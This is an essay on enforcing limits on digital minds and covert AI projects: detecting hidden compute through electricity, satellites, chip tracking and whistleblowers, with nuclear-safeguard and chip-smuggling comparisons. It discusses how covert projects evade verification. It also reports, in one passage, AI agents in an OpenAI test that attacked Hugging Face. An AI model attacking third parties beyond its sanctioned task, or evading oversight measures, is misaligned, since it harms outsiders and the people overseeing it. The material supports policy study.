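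Short-lived copies make the count more uncertain. Hanson expects most emulated work to come from "spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire at its end. A firm that replaced ten copies with ten new ones every hour would use 240 copies a day but never run more than ten at once. From outside, its output might look the same as that of ten accountants working around the clock.

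Emulations would make estimation easier in one respect, because copies of the same person running at the same speed should be about equally productive. Hanson also expects employers to want little variation among their workers. An official who knew the speed and yearly output of one licensed accountant would have a better benchmark than any survey of humans. But she would have to get the speed from the firm or its hardware, so she would no longer be relying only on outside evidence.

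A legislature could avoid part of the problem by capping the total thinking time of a firm's digital workers instead of the number of copies. This might work if the goal is to protect human wages, but it would be useless for limiting how many new persons exist.

Revenue is an even less reliable guide than output to how many digital workers a firm runs, because a firm can earn more by raising its prices. It might also use subcontractors, or ordinary accounting software that nobody considers a mind. A dishonest firm could hide its digital workers by splitting its clients among several companies or inventing a subcontractor abroad, while an honest firm twice as efficient as its rivals would look like an offender. An output estimate could justify an audit, and perhaps help justify a search warrant, but a court would need better evidence to convict.

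### How statisticians estimate undeclared human work

Statistical offices have a similar problem with people who work off the books. Italy's office has long used one solution, the labour-input method, which compares what households say about their jobs with what employers declare. If households report 100,000 builders and employers declare 80,000, about 20,000 builders probably work off the books. Statisticians then multiply this number by a builder's typical output to estimate undeclared production.

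The estimate is wrong if people lie to the survey, or if undeclared builders produce more or less than declared ones. It also covers a whole industry and doesn't identify any employer. For digital workers, the method would lose half its evidence, because an unregistered digital accountant has no household to survey. The owner, who also files the payroll return, would have to answer on the accountant's behalf.

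Economists have also estimated the shadow economy from electricity use. They assume that electricity use grows about as fast as the whole economy, declared or not. If electricity use rises by 5 percent and official output by 2 percent, they attribute the difference to growth in undeclared activity. They applied this method to the former communist countries of Europe in the 1990s.

The electricity method has well-known errors. Undeclared tutoring and child care use hardly any electricity. More efficient machines and steel mill closures reduce electricity use without reducing hidden work. The method also tracks only changes, so economists need a starting figure from another source.

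The electricity method would work better for digital workers than for tutors, because digital workers all need power. But lawful computing needs power too, and each new generation of chips does more work with the same amount, so national electricity figures would be a poor guide to the number of unregistered minds. Figures for a single site might be more useful.

### What 10 megawatts could be running

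Suppose an electricity company finds that a site uses 10 MW that nobody can explain. An accelerator with its share of other equipment uses very roughly 1 kW, so 10 MW could supply about 10,000 chips. The number of minds would be

unexplained power / (power per chip × chips per mind)

The site could hold 10,000 minds if each needs one chip, 10 if each needs a thousand, or 100,000 if ten can share a chip. It might also hold none, if the owner is training an ordinary language model or mining cryptocurrency. Until someone knows how much computing a mind needs, no one can use the electricity bill to narrow down the number of minds.

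At a large declared data centre, the unexplained 10 MW may also be an error in estimating how much power the declared work needs. The accounting firm's thirty unregistered copies would need only 30 kW at one chip each, which would be far too little to distinguish from such an error.

Electricity records are more useful for finding large undeclared sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well various methods would find hidden AI hardware as sites get smaller. Data centres use power steadily day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. However, cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories also use power steadily.

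Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, few enough for officials to check them all. The same source puts the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000. A hidden site of about 0.1 MW would also resemble an ordinary mid-size business, and electricity companies have millions of such customers. An owner who generated power on site might not appear in the companies' records at all.

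### Looking from above

Satellites can photograph a site without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that cooling equipment is the main feature distinguishing a data centre from other buildings, and that it becomes less distinctive as the site gets smaller.

| Size of site | Power | What an observer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large chillers beside a building of about 2,000 square metres |
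| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

Cooling towers are mostly found at very large buildings. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. In its test sample, the program found every site above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which used 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10 MW figure comes from this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

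Infrared cameras can also help find hidden computers, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. A supposedly empty warehouse that gives off several megawatts would justify an inspection. But the owner of a small installation could put it in a building that people expect to be warm, such as a bakery. Aircraft and drones can take more detailed pictures than satellites, though the pictures still show only the outside of the building. A foreign state can also refuse to let them fly over, but a government enforcing the law on its own territory wouldn't have this problem.

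Analysts can only estimate a data centre's capacity, even after they have found it. The research institute Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the power and computing capacity of the largest AI data centres. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes the institute as saying that actual cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice its model's estimate, depending on fan speed. A site that seems to have cooling for 10,000 chips might therefore have enough for as few as 5,000 or as many as 20,000. Epoch AI also says that it probably misses some obscure sites, and that data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing.

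The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several methods for monitoring future agreements on AI. The images provide an independent check on permits and company announcements, which aren't reliable enough alone. Under a law on digital minds, they could let inspectors confirm that a large data centre exists or has grown without visiting it. Someone would still have to examine the computers to learn how many minds they held and whether those minds were licensed.

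### Following the chips

Investigators who use purchase records don't need to recognise buildings, because a chip has a buyer wherever it ends up. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. However, the data centres it had located held only 15 percent of the chips, so investigators may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is.

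Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could identify many of the remaining owners, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. They think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule one out if its owner is actively hiding it.

Such accounting becomes uncertain when buyers lie, as chip smuggling shows. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of them, and the rest of the estimate allows for undetected smuggling.

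Trade statistics can give investigators a lead. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. A gap that large suggests the route is worth investigating, but it doesn't show who bought the servers or what they are running on them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. In a defence of the proposal, one MIRI researcher guesses that chips equivalent to between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s would escape a determined search. MIRI expects this number to fall over time as chips wear out and monitoring finds more of them.

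Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, imagines an agreement between the United States and China. The group estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, partly through chip companies' customer records, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The reader also gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for the secret project. One of the scenario's authors replied that this figure was before accounting for detection.

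These margins may be small enough for an agreement on the most advanced AI, because a project with 1 percent of the world's chips would progress slowly, but they are very large for a law on digital minds. At one mind per chip, unregistered minds could number between 10,000 and 500,000 under MIRI's range, and 1.5 million under the Plan A figure.

Home computers are another gap. Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming cards out of their analysis. MIRI thinks investigators would probably notice someone buying many gaming cards and modifying them for AI. That seems right for ten thousand cards, but buying two would attract no attention.

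Purchase records could replace inspection for people who don't own suitable chips, if the records are complete and digital minds can't run on other hardware. Inspectors could use the records only to locate the owners of such chips, and would still have to inspect those owners' computers.

### The people a covert project needs

MIRI argues that large AI projects are hard to hide, even if chips can sit unnoticed in a warehouse, because they need people who know how to use the chips. It estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to progress. A MIRI researcher guesses that without the 500 most important people, algorithms would improve at about a third of the present rate. An agreement could place auditors in the companies that employ these people to check that none of them moves to a secret laboratory.

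MIRI calls these guesses uncertain, and a wider definition of relevant staff gives far higher numbers. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) compares covert AI research with past weapons programmes and finds AI research harder to detect, because only data centres and chips leave much of a physical footprint and the research needs relatively few chips. MIRI cites early evidence that developers produced about two-thirds of recent AI innovations with less computing power than 16 H100 chips provide. Investigators may therefore have to concentrate on people.

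Baker and colleagues propose three ways to do so, each of which could help to reveal both hidden data centres and false declarations about known ones:

- Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations through a confidential channel with a narrow scope. Their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.
- Interviews may expose inconsistencies between the accounts of different employees. They fail if the people involved can lie well. Better lie detectors might help, though governments could abuse them.
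- Intelligence agencies can use informants, intercepted communications and hacking. A state can do this without the other side's consent, but it may find it difficult to prove the results to anyone else.

They describe the effectiveness of all three as unclear. Interviews, for instance, work much better against a large team than a small one. Suppose investigators interview 500 researchers, 20 of whom work on a covert project, and have a 10 percent chance of spotting each liar. If the chances are independent, they have an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of spotting at least one. With only three participants, the chance falls to 27 percent. If the interviewers also wrongly suspect 10 percent of honest people, they will accuse about 48 innocent researchers in the first case. Interviews can therefore help investigators choose which offices and computers to examine next, but rarely establish whether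 a covert project exists.

Financial records can give investigators the names of people to interview. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests looking for suspicious hiring and chip rentals, and talking to researchers and people close to them. It also suggests sting operations, in which agents pose as recruiters for a covert project, or as customers renting chips for one, and catch the people who agree.

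### How long a secret might last

A simple model shows how the risk of a leak depends on the number of people who know. Suppose each of n people has a probability p of revealing the secret in a given year, and that they decide independently. When p is small, the probability of at least one leak within t years is

P = 1 − exp(−npt)

For 1,000 people over five years, the chance of a leak, P, is about 2 percent if p is 0.000004 and 99 percent if p is 0.001. The table also gives the five-year chance for smaller groups.

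| People who know | p = 0.000004 | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 5% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 39% | 99% |

The values of p are illustrations, and no one seems to have measured p for a covert AI project. Researchers can't easily count the secrets that nobody revealed. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), for example, draws a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers, so it can describe why these people spoke but not how many colleagues with the same knowledge kept quiet.

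Its findings suggest what might raise or lower p. At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers apparently acted for moral reasons, though many also had other motives. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, and four of the thirty received death threats. Only 13 percent reported anonymously. A government could probably increase p by protecting informants and giving them a secure way to report anonymously.

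Moral motives for reporting might be weaker when the hidden workers are digital minds. An engineer who thinks the thirty unregistered accountants are just software may see only a licensing offence to report. The owner can also hire people who think this way.

It is unrealistic to assume that people decide independently. Colleagues share the same manager, pay and beliefs about the project, and one person's decision to speak may encourage others. When employees are all loyal for the same reason, a leak is much less likely than the formula suggests. Suppose investigators think a project of 1,000 people is equally likely to be very loyal, with p at 0.000004, or ordinary, with p at 0.001. Putting the average of the two values into the formula gives a 92 percent chance of a leak within five years. The correct answer is the average of the chances in the two cases, 2 and 99 percent, which is about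 51 percent.

A leak also has to reach someone who acts on it. *Snitches Get Stitches* (2020) found no formal model of whistleblowing in its review and proposed a game with five players: the whistleblower, a reporter, the boss whose wrongdoing she wants to expose, and one ally each for her and the boss. The boss tries to identify her, which is easier in a small team, so an anonymous channel would protect a whistleblower less among ten employees than among a thousand. So p is probably lower in small projects, which would make them even harder to detect than the table suggests.

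Even when a leak is almost certain, it may take a while. With 1,000 people and p at 0.001, investigators would have to wait about eight months for an even chance of a leak. With ten people, they would wait 69 years.

### When software replaces the staff

In the leak model, the chance of a leak depends on how many people know the secret and can tell someone. If AI systems take over the work of 990 employees in a project of 1,000, the chance of a leak within five years falls from 99 to 5 percent at p = 0.001, although the project is as large as before. MIRI's argument depends on people still doing most AI research, which is becoming less true. MIRI acknowledges that verification would be harder if AI systems could do the research, and gives this as a main reason for reaching an agreement soon.

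Emulated staff might have a conscience, but they would have trouble acting on it because their owner controls their network connection and can restore an earlier copy of anyone who becomes restless. A thousand copies of one loyal person would share that person's loyalty, so counting them as a thousand independent risks would be a serious mistake. Hanson expects emulations to agree to occasional simulations that they can't tell apart from reality. He thinks this would make them especially loyal, because an emulation in an unusual situation would suspect a test. If an investigator managed to contact an emulated accountant, the accountant might assume that the employer had staged the conversation.

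The AI Futures Project is fairly confident that a covert project would fail in its scenario. A reader on its blog quotes the group as giving such a project less than a 10 percent chance of both staying undetected and progressing fast enough to win. But someone who breaks a law on digital minds, such as a firm secretly running thirty extra digital accountants, only has to stay undetected, and the chance of that may be much higher than 10 percent.

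Running an existing digital mind also doesn't take the scarce expertise that MIRI relies on. When a reader of MIRI's proposal objected that a drug cartel could hire researchers who were willing to defect, a MIRI researcher replied that few people have the necessary knowledge and that most of them would face strong pressure not to help. That answer is reasonable for a project that has to invent something, but someone who has the file of an existing mind and a program to run it needs no researchers. If he works alone, nobody else can report him.

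Such a person may use no more electricity than a small heater, and his computer may look like any other in the purchase records. But he has to get the file from somewhere. Police could pose as sellers of stolen minds and search the computers of anyone who tried to buy one, much as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes that agents pose as recruiters. This would not catch an owner who already has the file.

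## What inspection and chip controls have achieved in practice

No agency has ever searched for unregistered digital minds. But nuclear inspectors have looked for secret weapons programmes for decades, and since 2022 American officials have tried to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Their successes and failures give some idea of how a search for digital minds might go.

### Nuclear safeguards

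The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states are keeping their promises to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Under these checks, called safeguards, each state declares its material, and inspectors visit to measure it, take samples and examine the seals and cameras they left on earlier visits.

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states. It carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, an average of a little over two each. Inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, so about 38 were in the field on an average day. In the early 2020s the agency's regular safeguards budget was roughly 150 million euros a year, and its safeguards department had more than 800 staff, fewer than 300 of them inspectors. That budget comes to about 11,000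 euros per day in the field, but it also covers laboratories, cameras, satellite images and analysts.

Iraq evaded this system before 1991. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors visited its declared reactors and fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year without finding anything missing. Meanwhile, thousands of Iraqis worked on a secret programme to enrich uranium, some of them in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The inspectors' job was to check declared material, and in practice they didn't visit places where Iraq had declared none. They uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave them the right to go anywhere. Even then, they needed satellite images and information from a defector to know where to look.

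An inspector who visited only the accounting firm's registered office would make the same mistake.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

The IAEA's main response to Iraq was the Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997 that states can choose to add to their existing safeguards. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, nuclear research and manufacture of certain equipment, such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask to visit places that the state hasn't declared as nuclear, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also wipe surfaces and have a laboratory test the dust for uranium.

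In 2019 and 2020 inspectors used these powers to visit three undeclared locations in Iran, and they found man-made uranium particles at each one. The discoveries didn't settle the case, and in June 2025 the IAEA was still asking Iran to explain the particles.

Showing that a country has no hidden activity is also much harder than checking what it has declared. The IAEA (2025) drew safeguards conclusions for 175 of the 190 states in 2024. According to an IAEA text on Energy Jobline (2025), the agency was still evaluating whether there was undeclared activity in 61 of the 175, and another 31 had no Additional Protocol in force. For these 92 states, more than half of the 175, the agency could vouch only for declared material.

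Inspectors also depend on the state to let them in. In January 2026, the IAEA told Iran that without declarations and access, it couldn't conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use (IAEA 2026). Iran replied that attacks on the country and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2009, and *Safeguards in 2025* lists readiness to return there among the agency's priorities. A government enforcing a law on digital minds at home could send police to a building whose owner refused entry. It couldn't do that at a data centre abroad, and a firm could move its digital accountants there within minutes.

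### Watching a factory gate

In 1988 American inspectors moved to the Russian town of Votkinsk to watch the gate of its missile factory around the clock. A treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed this, and Soviet inspectors watched a missile plant in Utah in return. The START treaty, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in 1994 and continued the monitoring at Votkinsk until the treaty expired in 2009. It allowed up to 30 monitors at a site. They patrolled the fence, measured the vehicles that came out, and could look inside any vehicle large enough to hold a missile covered by the treaty.

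This let the Americans learn how many mobile missiles the factory was producing without inspecting the factory floor or seeing how the missiles were made. Cheating was hard because a missile of that kind fills a railway wagon. Russia still disliked the arrangement enough that the successor treaty, New START, left it out.

Monitoring factory gates might work for chips, since only a few factories make the most advanced ones. But monitors would have to look for objects small enough to fit in a backpack, and someone would have to track each chip after it left. Guarding a data centre's gate would do much less to control digital minds, which can leave through a network cable or run inside the data centre without ever leaving.

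### Why a file is harder to guard than uranium

Nuclear inspectors rely on the fact that material doesn't multiply. They can work out how much is missing with a simple sum:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg, ships 30 kg and has 82 kg left. Then 8 kg are missing, which is the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. (In real plants, measurement errors complicate the sum.)

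Counting stock is useless for tracking digital minds, because copying one leaves the original in place. If the accounting firm sends a copy of a digital accountant to a warehouse, the firm's stock stays the same. Making bomb material takes uranium or plutonium and large specialised plants, whereas anyone with a suitable computer can copy a file. Uranium also leaves radioactive particles that a laboratory may detect years later, even after a clean-up, but an owner who erases a mind thoroughly may leave no trace of it.

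Chips are more like uranium in this respect, because nobody can copy them. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg investigation that found Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued servers equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but no court has established that, and there could be an innocent explanation. Still, investigators found the gap without knowing what any of the chips were computing.

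### How many AI chips got past export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers typically have a company in a third country, such as Malaysia, buy the chips legally, then relabel them and ship them to China.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, made one of the first estimates of how many chips get past the controls. It put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS 2025). An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended this estimate to 2025, and Epoch AI then made its own. The table gives all three in H100-equivalents, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

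| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Total through 2025 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million), ChinaTalk | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's total is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and roughly a third of China's. The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI based part of its method on the CNAS model.

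Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. One method counted chips that had allegedly left lawful supply chains and adjusted for undiscovered cases, which gave a median of 530,000. The other multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by their likely sales, which gave 700,000. Both methods require a guess about how much smuggling stays hidden. For the first, Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had uncovered about 25 percent of the total, but thought the true share might be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. It based the 25 percent partly on research on tax evasion, since nobody has measured the share for chips.

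Even a 25 percent chance of discovery may not deter smugglers, because the profits are large. In one deal on Epoch AI's list, servers that cost about $50 million sold for $103 million. To outweigh that $53 million gain at those odds, the penalty would have to be as bad for the sellers as losing more than $212 million, four times the gain. A long prison sentence might be enough to deter at least the people who would serve it.

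Smugglers also need suppliers, shippers and buyers, and Epoch AI notes that catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier deals. Someone who runs a stolen mind at home for his own use may leave no such evidence, so the detection rate for hidden minds would probably be lower than for smuggling.

### Two smuggling cases

The larger case became public in March 2026. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out charges against a co-founder of an American server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that the three used a Southeast Asian company as a false customer. It bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and a shipping firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China between late April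 and mid-May 2025 alone. The server maker is widely believed to be Super Micro Computer, which is not a defendant.

To pass inspections, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replica servers and showed them to the maker's auditors in August 2025. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras allegedly filmed the broker and another man using a hair dryer to peel off serial number stickers and move them. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the broker admitted four counts in October 2026, including conspiracy to violate export controls. The other two defendants hadn't pleaded guilty by then, and one was still a fugitive, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*.

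The Justice Department didn't say what first made officials suspicious. Epoch AI notes that the Commerce Department had held shipments to the false customer long before the indictment, so officials already had some reason for concern. Counting boxes in a warehouse was a poor test. The inspectors could have picked servers at random, switched them on, and checked that they could sign a message with their chips' keys, which a replica can't do.

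In the second case, from October 2026, prosecutors charged the owner of a California company, Earthmade Computer, with smuggling servers worth more than $300 million in 2023 and 2024. They say he sent them through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. The FBI, the Commerce Department and a Defense Department investigative service worked on the case together, but the article doesn't identify the tip or record that started the investigation.

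Journalists have found leads besides those in Bloomberg's work on Megaspeed. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies in the United States, some of which leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. Reporters could follow these deals because they involved companies, contracts and warehouses.

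Both prosecutions came late. The alleged Earthmade shipments ended in 2024, about two years before the arrest, and the larger scheme began around October 2023. A court can still punish smugglers after such a delay, but an abused digital mind would have waited far too long for help.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, is small for this job. In 2024 it had fewer than 600 employees, a budget of about $190 million for export controls of every kind, and one export control officer covering Southeast Asia. The servers allegedly diverted in those few weeks of 2025 were worth more than twice that budget. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls the bureau's resources "extremely constrained" and says they have made a crackdown almost impossible. The smuggling figures therefore partly reflect how little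 the United States has spent on enforcement, and a larger agency might have caught more.

### The Chip Security Act and similar rules

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make diversion easier to detect. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By November it was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, although the Trump administration hadn't endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

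In early December, the last committee chairman whose approval the act needed agreed to put it in the final defence bill. The act was not yet law, but its chances looked good because, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Another bill, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information and require the bureau to open an investigation of any credible report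 within 60 days, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

In November 2026, the Commerce Department announced limits on shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries where Chinese companies rent computing power. According to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*, the new rules require a licence to send advanced accelerators to any data centre that serves customers in countries barred from buying them. The rules therefore depend on who uses the chips as well as who owns them. A law on digital minds could similarly allow accelerator sales only to operators who check that customers running minds have a licence, although a customer could claim to be running something else.

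None of these measures would help a state much in finding digital minds on its own territory. The Chip Security Act covers exports, so an accelerator that stays in the United States wouldn't need a tracker.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, at first denied there was a problem. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that in August that year the company also opposed a proposal to put remote kill switches in exported chips. Nvidia argued that hackers could also use any secret way into a chip. An industry group that includes Nvidia called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

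On 30 November 2026, a few days before Huang was due to testify in the Senate, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer cloud providers that mainly rent out AI accelerators. The software uses server data and signal delay to confirm a chip's identity and location for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

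Nvidia's change of mind weakens the claim that tracking can't work. The company says the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is about 0.5 percent of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide, and less than a sixth of its median estimate of smuggled capacity. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will also inspect some sites in person, but hasn't disclosed any penalty for customers who don't comply.

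Fleet Intelligence would probably have exposed the dummy servers, because none of them could have responded to it. It does not check what a chip computes, so the thirty unregistered accountants could work undisturbed on tracked accelerators in an approved data centre.

### Data centre operators as enforcers

Governments could instead give part of the job to the companies that run data centres. These companies already keep customer accounts and can cut off a customer's access. Under the nationality principle, a government can also regulate a company based in its territory even when the company's machines are abroad.

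How far this would reach depends on who runs the world's data centres. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these made up 48 percent of the total investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment was 56 percent. Projects operated by Chinese companies made up 5 percent of total investment, though the researchers think that figure is too low because public information about China is scarce.

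They combine this with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If investment is a fair guide to capacity, the share that American law could reach is

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

or about 76 percent. The true figure could be higher, because nobody had identified an operator for 36 percent of the investment. Where the operator was known, American companies had about 75 percent, and applying that share to everything outside the United States would raise the total to nearly 89 percent. It could also be lower if Chinese data centres are missing from the sample. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction.

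Other governments have less control over data centres on their own soil than they may think. A country might want to protect digital minds when American companies run its largest data centres and American law imposes different duties on those companies. Richardson and colleagues expect that governments will have to negotiate such conflicts.

The 18 percent may matter more than the 76 percent for enforcing a cap or a ban. Someone hiding a few unregistered minds doesn't need a large, expensive data centre and can choose any operator, and more than half of the 775 projects had no identified operator. American companies could probably keep a million unregistered minds off their machines if each mind needed an accelerator and the companies knew what to look for, but they couldn't stop thirty accountants from moving to a small provider that doesn't check what its customers run.

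Even a willing operator may take days to find out what its own machines have done. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack began on 11 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI didn't discover until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI published its account, the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published the same month by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

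OpenAI had set up the test and had records of what the agents wrote to one another. A cloud company that rents machines to strangers would usually have much less information, particularly if the customer encrypts everything.

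## How many computers would have to be watched, and what that would cost

The cost of monitoring depends above all on the size of the smallest computer that can host a mind. Inspectors might have to watch roughly a thousand large data centres, or hundreds of millions of homes and offices. Both possibilities are consistent with published estimates, although an emulated brain seems to need much more hardware than some AI systems.

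### How much computing an emulation needs

In 1994 Hanson assumed that a brain model would need 10^15 instructions per second to run at ordinary human speed. An H100 chip performs about that many arithmetic operations per second, so by this measure one chip would be fast enough to run a mind. But Hanson also assumed that the model would need 10^15 bits of fast memory, or 125 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so holding the mind in memory would take about 1,600 of them.

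More systematic estimates come from a 2008 roadmap to brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute. Nobody knows how closely a program has to follow the biology before it behaves like the original person, so they list eleven levels of detail. Three of them span the range that matters here:

- Groups of neurons. The program treats the brain as 100 million populations of neurons with 10^13 connections.
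- Individual neurons. It models 10^11 neurons, each of which fires or stays silent, and 10^15 connections.
- Electrical activity inside neurons. It divides the neurons into 10^15 compartments and follows ten quantities in each.

Finer levels include proteins and single molecules. A simulation of every molecule would need 10^43 FLOP/s, which no foreseeable computer could supply.

The table converts these figures into H100s, at 10^15 FLOP/s and 80 gigabytes each. The last column shows how many emulations the world's AI chips could run at human speed if they did nothing else. It uses the total of 15 million H100-equivalents from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) and assumes each has the memory of an H100.

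| Estimate | FLOP/s | H100s for speed | Memory | H100s for memory | Emulations worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | 10^15 | 1 | 125 TB | 1,563 | 9,600 |
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 | 1 | 50 TB | 625 | 24,000 |
| Individual neurons | 10^18 | 1,000 | 8,000 TB | 100,000 | 150 |
| Activity inside neurons | 10^22 | 10 million | 10,000 TB | 125,000 | 1 |

Sandberg and Bostrom call their figures order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable". Even so, the memory figures make a large difference. For the accounting firm, thirty unregistered copies would need about 47,000 accelerators on Hanson's assumptions, and 3 million if individual neurons matter. At 1 kW per chip, even the smaller number would draw 47 MW, which is hard to hide. If the whole world could run only 150 emulations, the shortage of hardware would enforce a cap on copies more effectively than inspections could.

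The roadmap's survey of earlier estimates includes some much lower memory figures. Ray Kurzweil's 10^12 bits would fit on two H100s, though he also assumed 2 × 10^16 operations per second, which would require twenty. Christopher Cherniak's 10^13 bits would fill sixteen. Thomas Landauer's figure is the lowest, at only about 190 megabytes, but it measures what a person learns in a lifetime and excludes the brain itself.

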